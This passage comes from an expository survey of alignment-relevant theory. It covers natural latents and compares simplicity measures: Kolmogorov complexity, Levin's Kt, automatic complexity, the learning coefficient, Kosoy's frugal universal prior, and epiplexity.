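One of those theorems required infinitely many random variables, and Soares could not find a version that behaved well for finite numbers. He objected that the theorem therefore did not apply to a concept such as "window", since there are only finitely many windows. Another theorem assumed that a small summary of the observations exists, but Soares thought its existence was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

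The current theorems overcome the objection about infinity, because both versions work with as few as two observables or strings and have explicit error terms. The objection about existence still stands. In the probabilistic version, an exact natural latent over two variables exists only if some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the two variables are independent given that common value. This condition does not explain why windows or trees would satisfy it, even approximately.

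Soares also found it circular to define "window" by what someone could infer about one window from all the others. Wentworth has answered a similar complaint about defining "dog" by comparing concepts to clusters. A clustering algorithm calculates a cluster's typical properties from its members, and uses those properties to decide which things are members. Usually only a few combinations of members and properties are consistent with each other. This answers the charge of circularity well, although someone still has to choose which properties to measure. Wentworth expects most choices to produce much the same clusters.

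Soares is less optimistic. If researchers weaken the definition enough to include windows, Soares expects that a great many natural abstractions will qualify, and that which ones a mind uses will depend on its design, training and objectives. Kosoy's point about values gives one reason to expect this.

### What the string version adds

The isomorphism theorem for strings was to be expected from the probabilistic version. For any random variables,

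$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \le H(\Lambda'|X_1) + H(\Lambda'|X_2) + I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$$

The last term is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once Λ is known, so the inequality contains the central theorem for two observables. Shen reports that Andrei Romashchenko proved that linear inequalities of this kind hold for entropies exactly when they hold for Kolmogorov complexities, up to logarithmic terms, so the corresponding inequality for strings needs no new proof. Wentworth and Lorell only had to show that their conditions on near-shortest programs make the terms on the right small.

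The string version improves on the older one when two agents' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* addresses this problem. Suppose Bob uses a distribution P under which two million-bit observations share 1,000 bits. Alice gives P a weight of $2^{-50}$ and the rest to a distribution under which the observations are independent. By dominance, Alice's loss on data from P exceeds Bob's by at most 50 bits, which is tiny for data of this size. But before the data arrive, Alice expects the observations to share nothing, so Alice's natural latent is practically empty while Bob's holds 1,000 bits.

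In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell concede that their probabilistic theorems are not always robust to differences between the agents' priors, but say that the Solomonoff version is. For strings, a 50-bit difference adds only about 50 bits to the errors, because the conditions apply to the data themselves and not to what each agent expected. One reader correctly objected that this works only because both inductors observe exactly the same data. In the probabilistic version, Alice and Bob have to agree about the probabilities of the observables but need not have seen them. That assumption is more realistic for people, who learn the word "dog" from different dogs.

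A short translation program may also be too slow to run. Suppose the customer stores r, while the bartender stores r scrambled by a fixed one-to-one function that is easy to apply but hard to reverse. A short program can recover r by trying all $2^{1000}$ possibilities, so the two latents are equivalent under the theorem, even though the search is physically infeasible. Kosoy would like to know whether the theorem holds for efficiently computable substitutes for K, which would account for the computation such a search requires.

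## Whether the agendas mean the same thing by simplicity

Any efficiently computable substitute for K differs from K on some strings. Alignment researchers use or propose several measures of simplicity, including program length, program length plus a penalty for running time, description length in a restricted language, and the learning coefficient λ of singular learning theory. Sterkenburg points out that "compressible" is relative to a way of measuring descriptions, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution. A theorem about one measure therefore applies to another only if the difference between the two is bounded. The invariance theorem provides such a bound for program lengths on two universal machines, but not for these four measures.

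### Charges for running time

Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here t(p) is the number of steps that p takes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior builds a similar charge into a probability distribution.

Suppose two programs print the same data. The first, like a full simulation of physics, is short but slow, with 100 bits and $2^{200}$ steps. The second, like a good rule of thumb, is longer but faster, with 250 bits and $2^{20}$ steps. By length alone, the first is simpler by 150 bits. Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, which brings the totals to 300 and 270, so the second is simpler by 30 bits.

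Another measure, used in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), considers only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. As these limits rise, the measure falls to K, up to a constant, but no computable rule can determine how much further it will fall.

### Restricted languages

A restricted language can't express everything that programs can, but its descriptions are easier to work with. Finite automata, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in, are a standard example. Chen, Kjos-Hanssen and colleagues (2025) study automatic complexity, a measure based on automata that recognize a string. Jeffrey Shallit and Ming-Wei Wang introduced the measure as a computable alternative to K.

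Measuring simplicity with automata can rank sequences in the opposite order from measuring it with programs. For example, one sequence of $2^{20}$ bits (about a million) might have a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, and a 0 everywhere else, while another of the same length repeats a block of 1,000 coin flips. A program of a few dozen bits can generate the first, but the second needs a program of about 1,000 bits.

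Another measure of a sequence's complexity is the number of states in the smallest automaton that prints it without any input. The second sequence needs at most 1,000 states, one for each bit of the block. The first has a run of 524,287 zeros before its final 1, and the automaton needs a different state for each of these zeros, because if it returned to an earlier one, it would print zeros forever. By this measure, the first sequence is over 500 times as complex as the second.

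### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient belongs to a statistical model together with the distribution that generates the data, and not to a single string. It measures how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to

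$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Suppose a model has one parameter w, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and its loss exceeds the minimum by $w^2$. The values with loss within ε of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so V(ε) is $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and λ is 1/2. If the loss exceeds the minimum by only $w^4$, more values are nearly as good as the best one, and λ falls to 1/4.

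Two parameters normally give a λ of 1. But if the loss depends on them only through the term $(w_1 w_2)^2$, then λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Either parameter can take any value as long as the other is near zero, so the model behaves almost as if it had one parameter. Researchers therefore read λ as an effective parameter count, in which each ordinary parameter counts as one half.

The learning coefficient doesn't measure the complexity of anything the modeler fixed before the data arrived. Suppose model A has one adjustable parameter but contains a fixed table of 10,000 random bits, while model B has ten ordinary parameters and a 500-bit description. Model A is simpler by learning coefficient, at 1/2 compared with 5 for model B, even though its program is about 9,500 bits longer. This discrepancy doesn't arise when researchers compare two parameter settings of the same network, since both share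 the fixed part.

### A single machine for every sample size

Troiani and Murfet connect λ to the Solomonoff prior M through the Bayesian evidence

$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w) \prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w)\, dw$$

$Z_n$ is the average probability the model gives to the data, with each parameter setting w weighted by its prior density φ(w). M is a sum over programs and $Z_n$ is an integral, but a sum over small boxes of parameter settings can approximate the integral. The boxes have to shrink as data accumulate, because a small change in w changes the probability of a thousand observations much more than that of one.

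Troiani and Murfet build a single machine that works without the sample size n being specified. Building a separate machine for each n would be easy, but specifying n typically takes about log n bits, which is as large as the kind of term they want to isolate.

1. The machine starts with a box that contains every parameter setting.
2. Before the t-th observation, it halves the sides of the box until no move from the center to another point in the box can change the natural logarithm of any outcome's probability by more than $1/t^2$. At each halving, it keeps one of the smaller boxes, chosen at random according to their prior probabilities.
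3. It prints one observation, drawn from the model at the center of the current box.
4. It returns to step 2 and continues forever.

In Troiani and Murfet's example, each observation is a single bit, and the parameters $w_1$ and $w_2$ define a point in the unit square. The probability of a 1 is $(4 + w_1 + w_2)/16$. The machine draws the first bit using the parameters at the center of the square, where this probability is 5/16. It then picks one of the square's four quarters and draws the second bit using the parameters at that quarter's center. Before the third bit, it divides the square twice more, picking a quarter each time, which leaves a square with sides of 1/8. This square is also small enough for the fourth bit.

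The errors form the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., whose sum is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Since $e^{1.64}$ is about 5, this gives the factor of 5 between the machine's probability and the evidence, or 2.4 bits on a logarithmic scale. If the machine and its model together take $\ell$ bits to describe, dominance gives

$$-\log_2 M(X^n) \le -\log_2 Z_n + \ell + 2.4$$

Watanabe's theorem about the evidence then supplies the term λ log n. With 1,024 observations, $\log_2 n$ is 10, so this term is 50 bits when λ is 5 and 10 bits when λ is 1. If the two models fit equally well and their other terms match, the bounds differ by 40 bits, which is a factor of about a trillion in the lower bound on the probability M assigns to the data. Each doubling of the data adds 4 bits to this difference.

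This bound includes both notions of simplicity, with program length in the constant $\ell$ and the learning coefficient in the term that grows with the number of observations. A model with a smaller coefficient but a longer description can therefore have the worse bound until there are many observations. If the model with a coefficient of 1 takes 100 more bits to describe, its bound is worse until there are about 34 million observations.

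### Why the bound runs one way

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the length of M's code for the data, so two bounds that differ by 40 bits are compatible with identical code lengths. With a matching lower bound, a large λ would be evidence that the data have a long code under every computable predictor, since none can give a code shorter than M's by more than a constant.

Such a bound cannot hold in general. A fair coin is a counterexample, and so is a coin with any other computable bias, such as 1/3 or 1/π.

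A lower bound does hold when the true parameter is typical of the model's prior. If the parameter is drawn from that prior and the data are then generated from it, the average of $M(X^n)/Z_n$ over data sets is at most 1, because M's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to at most 1. The probability that M's code is more than ten bits shorter than the model's is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. But this argument does not cover the parameters that make singular models interesting, those at which λ is unusually small, because they normally have a total prior probability of zero.

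The theorem also assumes that the model gives every outcome at least some fixed minimum probability. Researchers who study trained networks usually measure a local version of λ, near the trained parameters. Applying the theorem to a small region around those parameters would require a description of the region, which adds to $\ell$.

*Proof idea*, an early sketch, aims to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. The network would then predict about as well as any program in that set. This is plausible because a program that needs only a few of a network's weights leaves the others free, so many settings of the weights compute it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains M similarly, weighting each hypothesis by the probability of sampling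 it instead of by the length of its shortest description. A short program and a small λ both mean that good hypotheses take up much of the prior. But random bits fed to a universal machine and random weights in a network give different priors, and nobody has yet bounded how far they differ.

### Kosoy's frugal universal prior

A small λ helps a Bayesian learner that can average over all parameters, but computing that average may be infeasible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for a "frugal universal prior" (Kosoy's term) with four properties.

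- It gives more probability to hypotheses with simpler descriptions.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in a feasible time, such as one polynomial in the lengths of the history and the description.
- If no mistakes are irreversible, a feasible algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound.

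Solomonoff's prior has the first two properties. Limiting how long programs can run doesn't supply the others, because it doesn't limit how long it takes to find a program or to act well in the world the program describes. For example, a program could give a reward whenever an agent enters the two prime factors of a certain 4,096-bit number. The program is short, and it is fast because checking an answer takes one multiplication. But the best policy requires factoring the number, and no practical method for doing so is known.

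Learning with a prior over fast programs is also computationally hard if pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers believe. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator with 2,000 bits of code turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A fast program of about 2,256 bits produces the output, so the prior gives the output far more weight than a typical random string. An exact Bayesian using this prior would soon predict the output with near certainty, but an efficient learner can do no better than guess each bit, since better predictions would distinguish the output from coin flips.

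Kosoy suspects resource limits work badly because they are unrelated to how the language builds large hypotheses from small ones. A world of 100 objects with ten states each has $10^{100}$ possible states, too many for any algorithm to list. People cope by treating most objects separately and planning on several time scales. Kosoy wants a language whose rules for building hypotheses have this structure, so that every hypothesis it can express is tractable.

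The most developed candidate language has two operations. One combines parts of the world that do not interact, and the other places a slow process above faster ones. The language has the third property because an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length. The regret bounds are still missing, and parts that never interact are a poor model of most of the world.

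String machines are more expressive. They use diagrams to assemble automata from smaller pieces, and in their most general form they can represent any Turing machine. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024) studies restricted versions that fall between Turing machines and finite-state transducers (automata that produce output) in expressive power. One motivation is to better approximate the Kolmogorov complexity of transducers, for use in frugal priors.

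Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as transformers, already learn with a frugal universal prior. If so, singular learning theory might help describe that prior. Kosoy gives this work a low priority, partly because academics already pursue it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

More recently, Kosoy has become less sure that a bounded Solomonoff prior must fail. Predicting a pseudorandom string requires finding its seed, which resembles guessing a password because neither has any structure to learn. One could allow a learner to do worse than a predictor that is given the seed, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of patternless bits. Kosoy conjectures that an efficient algorithm could meet this weaker standard. The evidence is that if pseudorandom generators did not exist, time-bounded complexity would be efficiently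 computable for average inputs, which suggests that these generators are the main obstacle. Kosoy acknowledges that this evidence is much weaker because it covers only average inputs.

### Epiplexity

Separating what a learner can learn from what merely looks random is also the aim of Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider programs that can both sample from a distribution and calculate its probabilities within T steps. For random data X, let $P^*$ be the program that minimizes

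$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program and the second is its expected loss on the data. For $P^*$, these are the epiplexity $S_T(X)$ and the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable.

In the generator example, K is at most about 2,256 bits, even with a time limit, provided the limit allows the generator to run. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the output of a secure generator has almost the largest possible time-bounded entropy, here nearly a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. By program length, the generator's output is simpler than 10,000 coin flips repeated a hundred times, but an efficient predictor's total loss is about a million bits on the output and about 10,000 on the repeated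 flips.

Searching through all programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler estimate is the area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss. If a network trains on a million tokens, and its loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3, the area is a million bits. A more rigorous method, which is 2 to 10 times slower, encodes a student network by how much it differs from its teacher at each step of training. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two rank data sets similarly.

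The area is directly related to the learning coefficient. For the ideal Bayesian learner in Watanabe's theorem, the total loss beyond that of the best parameter setting is about λ log n, so a coefficient of 5 and 1,024 observations would give an area of roughly 50 bits. In this special case, the simpler estimate of epiplexity and the learning coefficient measure nearly the same thing, but ordinary training need not follow the Bayesian curve.

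One experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

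| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, which produces periodic patterns | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30, which produces apparent randomness | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The programs that compute the final row from the first are almost the same length for every rule, so program length can't distinguish three data sets that affect a learner very differently.

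Another experiment uses chess games from Lichess. One version of the data lists each game's moves and then the final position. The other puts the position first, so the model has to infer which moves could have led to it. The second order produced higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although both versions contain the same facts. The difference vanished when little computing power was used, probably because the models learned only superficial statistics. Finzi and colleagues interpret the extra epiplexity as a richer understanding of the board, but the measure does not show what a network has learned or whether it will be useful for another task.

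### Approximations or replacements

Whether these measures approximate one ideal depends on how they change as limits on computation are removed. Program length under a time and memory limit approaches K. String machines can also form a series that ends with Turing machines. Levin's measure does not approach K, because it always includes a term for running time, but it uses the same programs as K and is always at least as large.

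The learning coefficient, by contrast, does not become K however much computing power increases, because it describes how the code length added by learning grows with the amount of data within a chosen model. It is best understood as an additional term in a code length, alongside the length of the model's description.

Epiplexity partly approximates and partly replaces the measure of structure for an observer with unlimited computation. The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy never increases as the time limit rises, as expected of an approximation from above. More computation usually increases the structure worth learning, but it can also reduce it. In the Game of Life, an observer with limited time can benefit from learning about the many kinds of moving patterns, while one with unlimited time can simulate the rules and ignore the patterns. Finzi and colleagues treat unlimited computation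 as the source of the problem, so they don't regard the limited observer's answer as a poor estimate of the unlimited observer's.

The distinction also matters for proofs. Up to small terms, Kolmogorov complexity obeys the identity

$$K(x) + K(y|x) = K(y) + K(x|y)$$

so describing two strings in either order takes the same number of bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy violates the corresponding identity if one-way permutations exist, which are rearrangements that are easy to apply but hard to reverse. Suppose the data are two random 1,024-bit primes and their product. If the primes come first, they take about 2,000 bits and the product takes none. If the product comes first, it takes about 2,000 bits, and an efficient predictor still needs about 1,000 more for one of the primes, after which division gives the other.

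Wentworth and Lorell's proof of the natural latents theorem could not rearrange the arrows in its diagrams freely if it used time-limited lengths. A diagram with an arrow from the product to the primes could then have an error of about 1,000 bits even though no connection is missing. Kosoy asked whether the theorem holds for efficiently computable counterparts of K. Showing that it does would require either a new proof or counterparts that obey the identity. Kosoy reports having invented efficiently computable counterparts, but had not published their definitions when asking the question, so other researchers could not check whether they obey the identity.
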